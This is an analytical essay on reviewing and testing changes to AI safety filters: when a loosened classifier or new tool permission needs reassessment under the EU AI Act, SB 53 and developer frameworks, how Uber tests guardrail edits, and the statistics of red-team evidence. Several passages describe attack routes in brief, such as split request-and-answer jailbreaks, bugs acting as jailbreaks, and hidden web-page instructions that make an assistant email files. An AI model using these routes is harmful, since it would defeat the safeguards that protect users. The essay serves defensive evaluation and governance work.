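Fable 5 launched in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that this was deliberate. The company's tests suggested that the model could give someone developing a biological weapon abilities they could not find elsewhere. Weapons work is also hard to distinguish from medical work, since making a live vaccine, for example, requires growing the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic estimated that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. In the calculation above, Anthropic considered H large enough to justify many false blocks.

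Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the written rules for what it allows and blocks, and described harmless uses in detail. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes. Anthropic then produced new training data from the revised rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that it would "still generally trigger" on harmful content and dual-use research. The update came about eight weeks after launch. Anthropic had tightened the hacking classifier much faster in June, when it had more reason to hurry.

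In Anthropic's own tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Fable 5 could therefore answer many more questions about symptoms, lab results and basic biology, and give clinicians more help. It still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, so Anthropic did not consider it usable for professional biology research or drug development.

The process was fairly thorough for a rule change, but Anthropic does not report the rate of false allows before or after it. The word "generally" allows for exceptions, and Anthropic does not report how many there were. The 85% figure does not show whether false allows increased, because a classifier that had become worse at recognising biology would also cause fewer fallbacks. Anthropic attributes the improvement both to a boundary that now allows more and to a classifier that better distinguishes harmless requests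 from dual-use ones. If the classifier's better discrimination explains all of the improvement, false allows need not have increased, but Anthropic does not separate the two effects. It also does not report whether any of the experts objected, or whether testers tried to jailbreak the new classifier before its release.

In September Anthropic described the 85% as a fall in how often the filter fired on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. The August figure covered all biology-related fallbacks, which would include correct ones. The September version is more reassuring about which requests the filter no longer catches, but it also leaves out any harmful requests that got through.

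Anthropic published more about its hacking filters for Fable 5.1 than about its biology filters. It reported fewer blocks on defensive coding, and the classifiers got a perfect score when it tested them on harmful examples. A perfect score cannot show how close a filter is to missing something, and attackers will not limit themselves to the examples tested. But a similar result for biology would have made a large loss of protection there much less likely.

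Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program loosens the rules for individual professional biologists who pass vetting. It gives them Mythos 5.1 with safeguards designed for professional research and leaves the other safeguards in place. Loosening the rules by person makes sense for dual-use work, because a legitimate researcher and an attacker may send the same request. However, the vetting then has to prevent some of the misuse that the filter would otherwise have to catch.

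### Loosening under another name

An access programme openly loosens the rules, but other changes that loosen them can look like maintenance. If loosening a rule needs more approvals than fixing a bug, an engineer under pressure to stop complaints has a reason to file the change as a bug fix, and may sincerely believe it is one.

If an engineer exempts a customer's account because a filter keeps stopping its nightly report, the exemption covers everything the account sends, including requests from anyone who steals its password. An allowlist entry that passes any text containing a certain phrase lets through the people who normally use the phrase and any attacker who learns to include it. An engineer might raise a threshold from 0.7 to 0.8 and record the change as "reducing noise", although it lets through every request that scores between those numbers. Disabling a slow rule may be the right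 way to end an outage, but the system loses that rule's protection until somebody remembers to turn it back on.

The term "false positive" makes this kind of mislabelling easier, because whether a block counts as a false positive depends on the policy. Anthropic announced that its newest hacking safeguards produced 60% fewer false positives, and said this was partly because searching for vulnerabilities is now permitted. A change log that recorded only the 60% figure would make the new permission look like a fix for mistaken blocks.

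A developer can loosen a system without changing its filters. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 originally sent blocked biology questions to Opus 4.8, but by August it was sending them to the newer Opus 5. If Opus 5 is better at biology, people whose questions are blocked now get more help than they did in June.

Developers can avoid much of this by classifying each change by its measured effect. They can compare the old and new versions of the whole system on stored prompts, as Cisco does for signatures, and list everything that only the new version allows. If the list contains anything, the change is at least partly a loosening, whatever its author called it. An empty list is less conclusive, because an allowlist entry may let through nothing new in last month's traffic but still help attackers later. Exceptions and disabled rules should therefore count as loosening by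 default.

When an edit to a set of signatures makes some rules stricter and others looser, the developer can often release the stricter part immediately and hold the rest for review. A retrained classifier cannot be split this way, because the same weights produce both effects. If the new classifier lets through anything harmful that the old one stopped, the developer should review the whole classifier as a looser rule.

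## When a rule change must be reviewed as a change to the model

A rule change is significant if it undermines part of the review that justified releasing the system. The developer must then redo that part before the change takes effect, as it would for new weights. Developers and lawmakers use three tests to decide which changes are significant, and the tests can produce opposite results for the same filter.

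### Three tests

Under the *weights test*, a developer reviews a change only if it alters the main model's weights. The test is quick to apply and leaves little room for dispute. The European Commission used a version of it in its guidelines on when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for a new one. The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) describes the threshold as one third of the computing power used to train the original. A rule edit involves no training of the main model, so it could never reach the threshold.

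Under the *behaviour test*, the developer runs the old and new versions of the whole system on the same requests, and reviews the change if the answers differ by more than a set amount. This can catch side effects that the weights test misses, such as the decline in Claude Code's coding caused by two sentences about response length. But the result depends on which requests the developer chooses.

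The *safety-argument test* starts from the developer's reasons for releasing the system. Suppose a developer argued that its model can write working exploits, but its filters stop 99% of requests for them and it bans accounts that keep trying. A change is significant if it makes any of these claims false or leaves one without evidence.

| Change | Weights test | Behaviour test | Safety-argument test |
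|---|---|---|---|
| New blocklist entry | Not significant | Rarely significant, unless the entry matches common text | Rarely significant, unless it blocks help that the developer promised to give |
| Disabled output filter | Not significant | Small effect on ordinary traffic, large effect on harmful requests | Significant if the argument relied on the filter |
| Retrained classifier | Unclear, because the new weights are not the main model's | Depends on the requests tested | Significant for claims about what the filter stops |
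| New tool permission | Not significant | Little effect if the test requests never need the tool | Significant if the argument assumed the model could not take such actions |

The behaviour test could miss the disabled filter. Anthropic's filters for weapons requests refused less than 0.1% of production traffic, so a developer that reviewed only changes affecting at least 1% of answers could switch off a similar filter without a review. On a set of weapons requests, the same change might alter nearly every answer. The developer therefore needs to test with the requests the filter was meant to stop, and it has to check the safety argument to identify them.

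Tool permissions raise a similar problem. When a developer first lets an assistant send email, the assistant's stored conversations will contain few requests to send email, and comparing the old and new rules on those conversations will show almost no difference. But if the developer had argued that malicious instructions hidden in a web page could at worst produce a wrong answer, that argument no longer holds, because the instructions could now make the assistant email a user's files to a stranger.

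After retraining a classifier, the developer should repeat the test attacks on the filter but has no reason to repeat a study of whether the main model can automate AI research. The weights test does not allow for this partial review, because it either requires full model review for every retrained classifier or treats new weights as a settings change.

Even a blocklist entry can occasionally be significant. If a developer justified releasing a companion chatbot partly on the grounds that it could direct suicidal users to a helpline, blocking the word "suicide" would undermine that justification.

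The safety-argument test is the best of the three, but it depends on how precisely the developer wrote the argument. A claim that the safeguards are "robust" is too vague for any edit to contradict. The developer also usually judges its own argument, and may approve a series of edits that are each too small to matter. Stating the argument in numbers helps with both problems, as does comparing each new version with the launch version rather than the previous one. If ten edits each lower a filter's catch rate by half a percentage point, the tenth comparison will show a loss of five points.

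The other tests are still useful additions. A developer can review every change to the main model's weights without treating unchanged weights as proof of safety, and can use the behaviour test to look for effects nobody predicted.

### "Substantial modification" in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places its heaviest requirements on high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or serve as safety components in medical devices. Before selling such a system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment to show that it meets the requirements. A substantial modification requires a new assessment.

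Point 23 of the European Commission's *Article 3* defines a "substantial modification" as a change made after the system has gone on the market or into service that was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment". The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or result in "a modification to the intended purpose" that the provider assessed.

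The definition covers whole systems and does not mention weights, so weakening a filter on a high-risk system would count if the provider had not planned for it and it affected compliance with, for example, the accuracy, robustness or risk management requirements. This is close to a safety-argument test, with the conformity assessment as the argument. The definition also gives providers a reason to describe likely changes in the first assessment, since changes planned there are excluded.

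*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, supports this reading. It proposes that official guidance list the kinds of change that may affect compliance, including reconfigured input or output filters, replaced guardrails, altered safety thresholds, new external tools, and system prompts that unlock new capabilities. A change on the list would not automatically be substantial. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the companies that gave support or input to the series, although CERRE says they bear no responsibility for its contents.

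CERRE's examples show how hard it can be to apply the definition. In one, a retailer lowers the shortlist cut-off in a hiring system, using settings that the vendor provides. The system's risks may shift even though nobody has changed its code or training data. In another, a hospital connects AI systems from four vendors. Under a plan declared in advance, the first vendor recalibrates its model, which scores patients' risk before surgery. The update is probably not a substantial modification of that system. But another vendor's system uses the scores to set its alarm thresholds on the ward, and may now miss patients who are getting worse. Safety filters can form similar chains, as Anthropic's probe and classifier do.

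The Act's concept of substantial modification comes from EU product law. The Commission's *Blue Guide* to that law, as CERRE summarises it, treats a modification as substantial if it takes the product outside its original risk assessment, creates a new hazard or raises the level of risk, and so requires new protective measures. Disabling a filter that the assessment relied on would probably meet this definition, but most new blocklist entries would not. The *Blue Guide* also allows manufacturers to skip tests of anything the modification does not affect, so a new assessment can be much smaller than the first.

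A customer that makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system becomes its provider under the Act. An employer that disabled the safeguards in a hiring tool might therefore have to carry out the new conformity assessment itself.

The definition has little effect on general-purpose chatbots. Most are not high-risk systems and have never had a conformity assessment, so, as CERRE points out, there is no assessed baseline to compare a change with. Loosening Fable 5's hacking filters would probably not be a substantial modification under Article 3(23), even if it helped attackers a lot.

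The definition also has little practical force yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, kept the definition but delayed the high-risk requirements. For listed uses such as hiring, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by those dates do not have to meet the requirements until their design changes significantly, and providers could argue about whether a filter is part of the design. The Commission's notice *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* promised guidance on substantial modification during 2026.

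The same regulation added a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives December 2026 as the date the ban takes effect. The ban applies even to a system not designed for this purpose if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The regulation lists runtime prompt guardrails and content filters as possible safeguards. A provider could therefore turn a legal product into a prohibited one by switching off an image filter, without changing the model's weights.

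### Updating a Model Report under the EU code of practice

The AI Act sets separate obligations for providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, which it describes as posing systemic risk. Providers can meet these obligations by following a voluntary code of practice. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part. Before putting a model on the market, a company that has signed the code writes a Model Report for the EU's AI Office that explains in detail why the model's systemic risks are acceptable. The report must also list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

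The company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the justification "has been materially undermined". This is the safety-argument test in almost its pure form. The code gives five examples of such grounds:

- One of the conditions listed in the report has come about.
- The model's capabilities, tendencies or means of acting have changed materially, for instance through further training, access to more tools or more computing power per answer.
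- People use the model, or build it into other systems, in materially different ways.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one.
- New developments suggest that the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate.

A new tool permission fits the second example if its effect is large enough. A weakened filter is not on the list, but it would count if the justification depended on the filter. The code lists input and output filtering as a safety mitigation. Its rules on when companies must reassess their overall safety frameworks also include, as an example of changed risk, mitigations that become "materially less effective". A slight loosening might not count, because the justification must already include a safety margin for mitigations that someone circumvents or deactivates. A company could decide in advance what counts by listing a condition such as "the filter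 stops less than 98% of our test attacks".

The deadline for updating the report after weakening a filter is less clear. If the company deliberately changes a *model*, it must finish the risk assessment and the updated report before the change reaches the market. In other cases it has "a reasonable amount of time" after learning of the problem. The chapter applies to models, not AI systems, so a company could argue that a filter is part of the system and that it can update the report after the change.

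That argument is weak. The report must describe each version of the model on offer, including differences in mitigations, which suggests that the same weights behind a weaker filter can be a separate version. The code is also meant to be read in light of its aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk. Extra time makes sense for an incident that surprises the company, but not for a change it planned. Still, the wording leaves a loophole, which the AI Office could close with a sentence of guidance.

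An update requires a full assessment, but the company need not repeat earlier work that is still appropriate. It must give the AI Office the updated report within five business days of confirming the update. The AI Office can accept a delay of up to 15 business days if it believes the company is acting in good faith and receives an interim report without delay.

Companies must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, but they can skip an update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and means of acting have not changed. A company that had only loosened its filters might claim this exemption. It would then have to update the report only if it thought the loosening had undermined its justification.

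The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the underlying obligations took effect on 2 August 2025 and that the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026. Models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Under the July 2026 regulation, the Commission will publish an assessment of whether a code of practice is adequate, but can no longer approve one through a binding implementing act.

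The institute GovAI is concerned about how much the present rules leave to providers. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* argues that evaluations have concentrated on standard public releases and covered trusted access programmes less consistently. These programmes give selected users different access, which may materially change a model's biological risk. Anthropic's programme for vetted biologists, for example, gives them looser filters on the same weights. GovAI also finds it hard to determine whether safeguards remain effective after release. More monitoring could help. According to the German trade article *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, the AI Office told signatories in July 2026 that data on how people use a model can feed into its risk assessment. Such data might reveal that a filter has become less effective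 even though nobody edited it.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk.

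SB 53 does not define "substantially modified". It requires these larger developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide when a modification requires a new report, so each can choose its own test. The law defines a frontier model by the number of computing operations used to train it, including later fine-tuning. A developer could therefore reasonably conclude that editing a filter, even to weaken it, does not modify the model and requires no new report.

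A developer might still break the law even if the model was not "substantially modified". SB 53 requires larger developers to follow their own frameworks, and it forbids materially false or misleading statements about how developers manage catastrophic risk. A company that advertised a biology filter and then quietly switched it off could violate both provisions.

New York's RAISE Act will probably give the same result as California's law, because both apply the trigger of a substantially modified model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's, and the amended version takes effect on 1 January 2027. In both states, whether a weaker filter counts as a substantial modification depends mostly on what the developer has written in its framework.

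### A Chinese standard that calls for frequent edits

China's national standard for the security of generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. Under the standard, providers should maintain a library of forbidden keywords and keep it updated. They should also repeat their security assessment after important updates to the model. The standard is formally a recommendation, but providers have reason to follow it because they must show regulators that a public service is secure.

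This approach resembles the weights test because it treats keyword edits as routine maintenance and important model updates as grounds for reassessment. A provider that put every new keyword through full model review would struggle to keep its library current, so the standard effectively requires a faster route for rule changes. That works well for adding keywords, but deleting them is also an edit and would not trigger reassessment, even though it could leave the library without the coverage the standard requires.

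### Developers' own frameworks

SB 53 leaves the choice of test to developers, so their frameworks matter. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework comes closest to the safety-argument test. It covers any significant change in how OpenAI deploys an existing model if the change means the earlier reports on capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably apply. The framework's examples are letting customers fine-tune the model, releasing its weights and adding significant features. Removing a major filter would also fit this wording, because the safeguards report relies on the filters.

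The framework also allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable protections. OpenAI would have to announce the change, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the other developer. The German article reports that the AI Office would accept such a "marginal risk" clause only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence. That seems right, because a competitor's weak filter may reduce the extra harm OpenAI's model could do, but it is not evidence that OpenAI's original safety argument still holds.

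Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a safety case, a documented argument that the risks are acceptable, before the company releases a model with certain dangerous capabilities. The company updates the case after release as testers find new attacks and its understanding of the threats changes. These updates mainly address safeguards that attackers have learned to defeat. The company could also use the safety case to judge a proposal to relax a filter, but the framework is less explicit about that than OpenAI's.

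Until early 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required a new comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective training compute, or after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and better techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Weakening a filter would not have met either condition. The 2026 version relies on risk reports every three to six months, which cover safeguards as well as capabilities. These reports ensure that somebody eventually reconsiders the whole argument, but a filter that Anthropic loosened just after one report could be in use for months before the next.

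### Replacement in kind

Chemical plants have a much narrower exemption from review. Under the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration's 1992 process safety standard, companies that handle highly hazardous chemicals need written procedures for managing changes to their equipment, technology and operating procedures. The only exception is a "replacement in kind", defined as one that satisfies the design specification. A worker can replace a worn valve with another that meets the same specification without review, but if the specification names the alloy, a valve made of a different alloy needs review even if it fits the pipe and the engineer is sure it is safer.

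To apply the exemption, people only have to check that the specification is still met, which is easier than judging whether a change is low-risk and harder to fudge. In an AI system, restarting a crashed filter from the same file on an identical server would qualify. So would rewriting a signature to run faster, if the engineer could prove that the new version flagged exactly the same text. A new blocklist entry would not qualify, however harmless, because it changes what the filter is supposed to block.

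A retrained classifier would almost never qualify as a replacement in kind, because developers cannot fully specify what it should do. A target such as "refuses 0.1% of ordinary conversations" is not enough, because two filters can both meet it and still block different requests. Even an identical file may not qualify if the system around it has changed. For example, an unaltered probe may give meaningless scores when an engineer attaches it to a new model.

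## Testing a rule change before release

Few rule changes are replacements in kind, so developers have to test most of them, including those that do not need full model review. Suppose a bank adds a rule forbidding its customer assistant to change one customer's contact details for another. The bank has to test that the assistant refuses such requests however people phrase them, and that it still refuses everything else it should. The bank also has to test legitimate requests, because testing only fraud attempts won't reveal whether the rule locks out honest customers. Customers must still be able to update their own details, and the new rule has to work alongside existing ones, such as a rule that lets someone with power of attorney manage a parent's account.

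### How Uber tests an edit

Pal and colleagues describe how Uber tests a new version of its lists of allowed and forbidden requests. Engineers clone the current set instead of editing lists that are in use, then edit the clone and freeze a copy of it. Later edits do not affect the frozen copy, so Uber releases exactly the version it tested.

The team divides its examples before it writes the edit. It uses some, the discovery pool, to work out what to change and holds the rest back for testing. Near-duplicates, related conversations and variants from one attack campaign stay on the same side of the split. Otherwise an engineer could write a new entry after reading an attacker's message and then test it on almost the same message. Uber also limits how many examples come from any one source, so a single user cannot dominate the results.

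The held-out examples need correct answers, which curated and synthetic examples have from the start. For live traffic, a stronger model judges whether the agent should have handled the exchange. It sees the exchange and a description of the agent's purpose, but not the guardrail's decision. Independent reviewers settle the cases where the stronger model and the guardrail disagree. They also check a sample of the cases where the two agree, since both could be wrong.

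Uber then tests the edited lists on three separate pools. The golden pool holds clear-cut cases. The adversarial pool holds jailbreaks, attempts to plant instructions, and difficult borderline requests. The production pool is a sample of live traffic. Uber sets thresholds in advance for security, usefulness, reliability and speed, and accepts an edit only if it meets every threshold on all three pools. A single combined score would be much less safe. In a test with 2,000 ordinary requests and 100 attacks, a filter that handled every ordinary request correctly but missed half the attacks would still score nearly 98%.

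The speed requirement can rule out filters that catch more attacks. Uber tried one guardrail model that let through 7% of a set of generic attacks, while the model it chose let through 15%. But the first model's median response time was 150 milliseconds, and Uber wanted responses in under 100. An edit that passes every threshold goes to an independent human reviewer, and then to shadow mode.

### What one round of edits achieved

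Pal and colleagues measured the effect of revising an allowlist on 2,000 benchmark messages, 996 of which the guardrail should have blocked. With the original list, it let through 99 of those (9.9%). The researchers studied the mistakes, tightened entries that were too broad and clarified what was out of scope. With the revised list, the guardrail let through 47 (4.7%). The number of legitimate messages it wrongly blocked barely changed, going from 37 of 1,004 to 36.

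The guardrail's false-allow rate halved, but nearly all of the improvement was on harmless requests outside the agent's job, such as asking a banking assistant to book a flight. The number of attacks it missed fell only from 16 to 15. Developers should report the two kinds of request separately so that readers don't assume protection against attacks improved as much as the overall rate.

The researchers had also revised the list after studying its mistakes on the same messages, which makes the result look better than it should. They therefore repeated the process on separate parts of the benchmark and tested each version on messages that had not been used to revise it. False allows fell from 11.0% to 4.8%, so most of the gain was real. However, many of the benchmark's attacks come from shared templates, so the test messages can still closely resemble those used for the revisions.

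The results also depend on what the testers count as a mistake. The benchmark includes 180 mixed messages, which combine a legitimate request with a forbidden one, and the guardrail blocked 92.2% of them. For the same decisions, the false-block rate is 3.6% if mixed messages should be blocked and 17.1% if they should be allowed. Developers should decide what counts as a mistake before they see the results.

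Adding a blocklist to the revised allowlist raised false blocks from 3.6% to 8.2% and cut false allows from 4.7% to 2.0%. Pal and colleagues prefer the allowlist alone, which had the higher overall accuracy. But accuracy counts both kinds of mistake equally, and it depends on the benchmark's even mix of messages. For the hypothetical service with 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful, the same rates would mean about 460,000 more false blocks a day to stop about three more harmful requests. That would be a bad trade for most products. But the blocklist also cut missed attacks from 15 to 4, which could matter more than the false blocks if the attacks were dangerous enough.

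Rule interactions are easier to predict if software applies the rules in a fixed order of precedence. *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) describes such a system for authorising AI agents' actions. A matching prohibition always overrides a permission, and an action that matches no rule goes to a person for review. Adding a prohibition can therefore only make the system stricter, whatever the other rules are. Uber's guardrail does not guarantee this, because a language model interprets both lists together.

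### Keeping earlier protections

An edit can accidentally remove a protection. In an example from *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026), a prompt update dropped a firm reminder about policy, and the score for policy violations rose from 0 to 0.12 in an automated check before release. The developers reversed the update and added another check to catch similar mistakes.

A regression set is a fixed collection of tests that developers rerun after each change. In *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, Zhou (2026) recommends building it from the product's core tasks and past failures. Developers should rerun it when they change the prompts, the model or the documents the model consults. The new answers need not match the old ones word for word, but refusals should be no weaker than before. When testers find a new way past the safeguards, the team turns it into a permanent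 test. Without such additions, the set becomes outdated as attackers and users change their behaviour.

Regression tests can stop harmful releases, but they can also make a system less accurate. *Trace2Policy* (2026) describes software that turns records of experts' decisions into rules for handling shipping documents. Its developers released a redesign without running it on a fixed benchmark, and accuracy fell by 9 to 11 percentage points. Their usual standard, which allows a drop of at most two points, would have blocked the release. But when they tested an automatic regression check, it lowered accuracy at categorising cases by about five points and did not improve the choice of action, so they switched it off. One possible reason is that a strict check rejects edits that break a few old cases but fix many more. For safety rules, a developer could forbid any loss on the most dangerous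 requests and tolerate small losses elsewhere.

### Comparing old and new decisions

To apply the behaviour test, a developer has to measure how far the new version's decisions differ from the old one's. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, a conceptual paper without experiments, propose a simple measure of this drift:

D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)]

Here x is a request, and g is the type of outcome a version produces, such as answering, declining, passing the request to a person or authorising an action. If the type of outcome changes for 120 of 10,000 stored requests, D is 1.2%. Reviewers can then inspect those 120 requests. A high D does not mean the edit is bad, since the new outcomes may be better. Abbas and colleagues recommend using both a lasting regression set and a fresh set of requests unlike the old ones.

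The measure cannot detect a change in what an answer says. If an edit to the system prompt makes a medical assistant give the wrong dose, both the old and new versions still count as having "answered", so D stays at zero. Developers therefore also need to score the answers for correctness.

D also combines changes in opposite directions. Of those 120 requests, 60 might be newly blocked and 60 newly allowed, which would leave the overall block rate unchanged. *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of models that judge whether events in a video are physically possible, reports a similar effect. Fixing a fault in the study's test software changed 41 of 2,024 verdicts but moved accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues list newly allowed, newly reviewed and newly denied cases separately, so that people can inspect each list before a policy takes effect. *AgentDevel*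 (2026) decides whether to release a new version of an agent by counting how many tests it newly fails and how many it newly passes.

Some decisions will change even if nobody has edited the rules, because a language model may give different answers to the same input. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) tested five models that use a written policy to judge whether an AI agent behaved safely. Repeated runs of an identical prompt disagreed 0.7% to 6.8% of the time, depending on the model, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness. A developer should therefore run the old version twice on the same requests and compare the results before comparing it with the new version. If the two runs of the old version differ on 6.8% of requests, and the new version differs from the old on 8%, most of that 8% is noise.

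Weng and colleagues also reworded the policy in ways that three annotators agreed did not change its meaning. Moving the exceptions to the front flipped 9.1% of one model's verdicts, beyond the noise. The most capable model they tested showed no effect. When the researchers made the policy more lenient, 32% to 71% of verdicts changed, almost all from unsafe to safe. The models were therefore following the policy, but most were also sensitive to its layout. An edit that only tidies a policy's wording is not a replacement in kind and needs the same comparison as any other edit.

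### Removing prompt lines one at a time

Comparing two versions shows that behaviour has changed but not which line caused the change. To find that line, engineers can remove each one in turn and rerun the tests. Anthropic did this with Claude Code's length limits and now does it for changes to the product's system prompt.

*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) illustrates the method with a prompt containing an arithmetic puzzle. The researchers divided the prompt into three parts, removed each in turn and sampled five answers each time. All five answers changed without the instruction to convert units, and none changed without the instruction to report a smaller number than the calculated one. Only one changed without the puzzle's figures, because the model usually guessed 1, which had also been its original answer. A part of a prompt can therefore be essential even if removing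 it seldom changes the output on a particular test.

Five samples are also very few. If removing a line changed 45% of answers, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no change in five tries. Testing lines individually can also miss the effects of combinations, which mattered in the Claude Code case too. If two lines both require the model to protect customers' addresses, removing either may have no effect, and an engineer might conclude that neither is needed. Testing every pair would reveal this, but a prompt with 40 lines has 780 pairs.

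### How many tests are enough

Developers often report that a filter stopped every attack in a test, but the strength of this evidence depends on the number of attacks. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, which is the highest failure rate compatible with a perfect result at 95% confidence. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. By this rule, the failure rate could still be as high as 3% after 100 tests without a failure, and it takes 3,000 such tests to lower that limit to 0.1%.

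The tests have to be independent, and rewordings of the same request are not. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies a standard correction that divides the number of tests by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of tests in each group of similar requests and ρ measures how alike the results are within a group. If 3,000 requests come in groups of 25 and ρ is 0.1, they are worth only about 880 independent ones. The limit on the failure rate then rises from 0.1% to about 0.34%, though Kaur warns that this substitution is only approximate.

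Detecting a small increase in false blocks takes more tests. Suppose the old filter wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate requests and the new one blocks 1.5%. If the developer tests each version on a different random sample, the number of requests needed per version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two false-block rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the increase if it is real. The answer is about 7,700 requests per version.

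Testing both versions on the same requests is more efficient than testing them on separate requests, because only the changed decisions matter. If the versions were equally good, each change would be equally likely to go either way. Six changes would then all go the same way about 3% of the time, and five about 6%, so a test at the usual 5% level needs at least six changes. In the best case, where the new filter blocks an extra 0.5% of requests and unblocks none, about 1,600 requests are enough. If random variation also flips 0.25% of decisions each way, the developer needs about 3,100. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared 40 real pairs of language models and found that testing both models on the same questions reduced the number needed by a median factor of 2.15.

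| What the developer wants to show | Assumptions | Requests needed |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate below 0.1% | No failures; independent tests | About 3,000 |
| Failure rate below 0.001% | No failures; independent tests | About 300,000 |
| False blocks rose from 1% to 1.5% | Different requests for each version | About 7,700 per version |
| The same rise | Same requests; the new filter only adds blocks | About 1,600 |
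| The same rise | Same requests; noise flips 0.25% each way | About 3,100 |

Many test sets are small. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026), a study of AI agents, reports that its comparison on 60 tasks had only about an 8% chance of detecting a true improvement on 5% of them. Finding no significant difference on such a small set is therefore weak evidence that a rule change had no effect.

To show that an edit did no harm, the developer has to decide in advance how large a change would matter. *SafeStart* (2026), a study of how a cost-saving way of running models affects their refusals, treats a change as zero only if its 90% confidence interval lies within three percentage points of zero. That margin would be far too wide for a filter with a false-block rate of 1%, because an edit could nearly quadruple the rate and still pass.

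### Why attackers break the assumptions

The rule of three assumes that the tests are a random sample of the requests the filter will receive. A surgeon's past patients are roughly a random sample of future ones, but attackers search for requests that a filter misses and reuse whatever works. If a filter fails on one phrasing in a million, random tests will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who finds that phrasing can get through every time.

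A developer therefore cannot infer a limit on failures in real use from a perfect test result without some reason to think the test requests resemble real ones. Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user requests. The test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real requests. But the real requests were mostly ordinary, so the comparison does not show how closely the test prompts resemble real attacks. Even without attackers, error rates depend on the mix of requests. Pal and colleagues report false blocks below 1% and false allows below 2% in production, both much lower than on their benchmark.

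The number of messages an attacker sends does not measure how much evidence a test provides. An expert who sends 100 messages, each based on the response to the last, has made one attempt, not 100 independent ones. But that attempt can provide more evidence than thousands of fixed prompts. Suppose a team of testers would beat a weak filter 90% of the time and a strong one 10% of the time. If the team fails, the odds that the filter is strong rise ninefold. If the team would instead beat the strong filter 85% of the time, its failure raises those odds by only 50%. A developer can estimate such rates by having the same team attack a filter known to be weak. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build reference models of this kind but almost never report how often testers succeed against them.

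Automated attackers also have a limitation, because they sometimes refuse to attack when a human attacker would not. Pal and colleagues had six language models attack Uber's guardrail, giving them different amounts of information about it. In the worst case, the attacker had the exact list of allowed requests, and the guardrail still blocked over 85% of attacks by the most capable model. But the attacking models refused to produce a first attack between 17% and 71% of the time, because their developers had trained them not to.

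### Testing the whole system with human attackers

While developing its filters for weapons requests, Anthropic found that bugs in the surrounding software could work as jailbreaks. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that developers need end-to-end tests, which send a request through the complete system as a user would. Even a perfect classifier can't block requests that a configuration error keeps from reaching it. Uber's guardrail rejects very long prompts, about 2.1% of production traffic, before they reach the classifier, so a test of the classifier alone would not cover that step. End-to-end tests can miss faults too. They did not catch the Claude Code bug that made the model forgetful, partly because it arose only in sessions that had been idle for a long time.

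Filters can also miss attacks when each one checks only part of an exchange. An earlier Anthropic system used one classifier for requests and another for answers, and attackers got past both by making the request and the answer each look harmless on its own. Anthropic replaced the pair with one classifier that reads the answer together with the request. Testers found two serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 attempts on the new system, compared with 13 in 695,000 on the old one. The rate fell by about half, although with only two findings the difference could be due to chance.

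Cunningham and colleagues also recommend regular human red-teaming, in which people try to break the safeguards as an attacker would. Synthetic tests are quick enough to run after every edit, but a team that relies on them alone may build a filter that does little well beyond passing those tests. Anthropic paid testers up to $35,000 for methods that worked across eight questions about weapons. It also gave them sample questions and the scoring criteria, which made their reports more useful and easier to assess.

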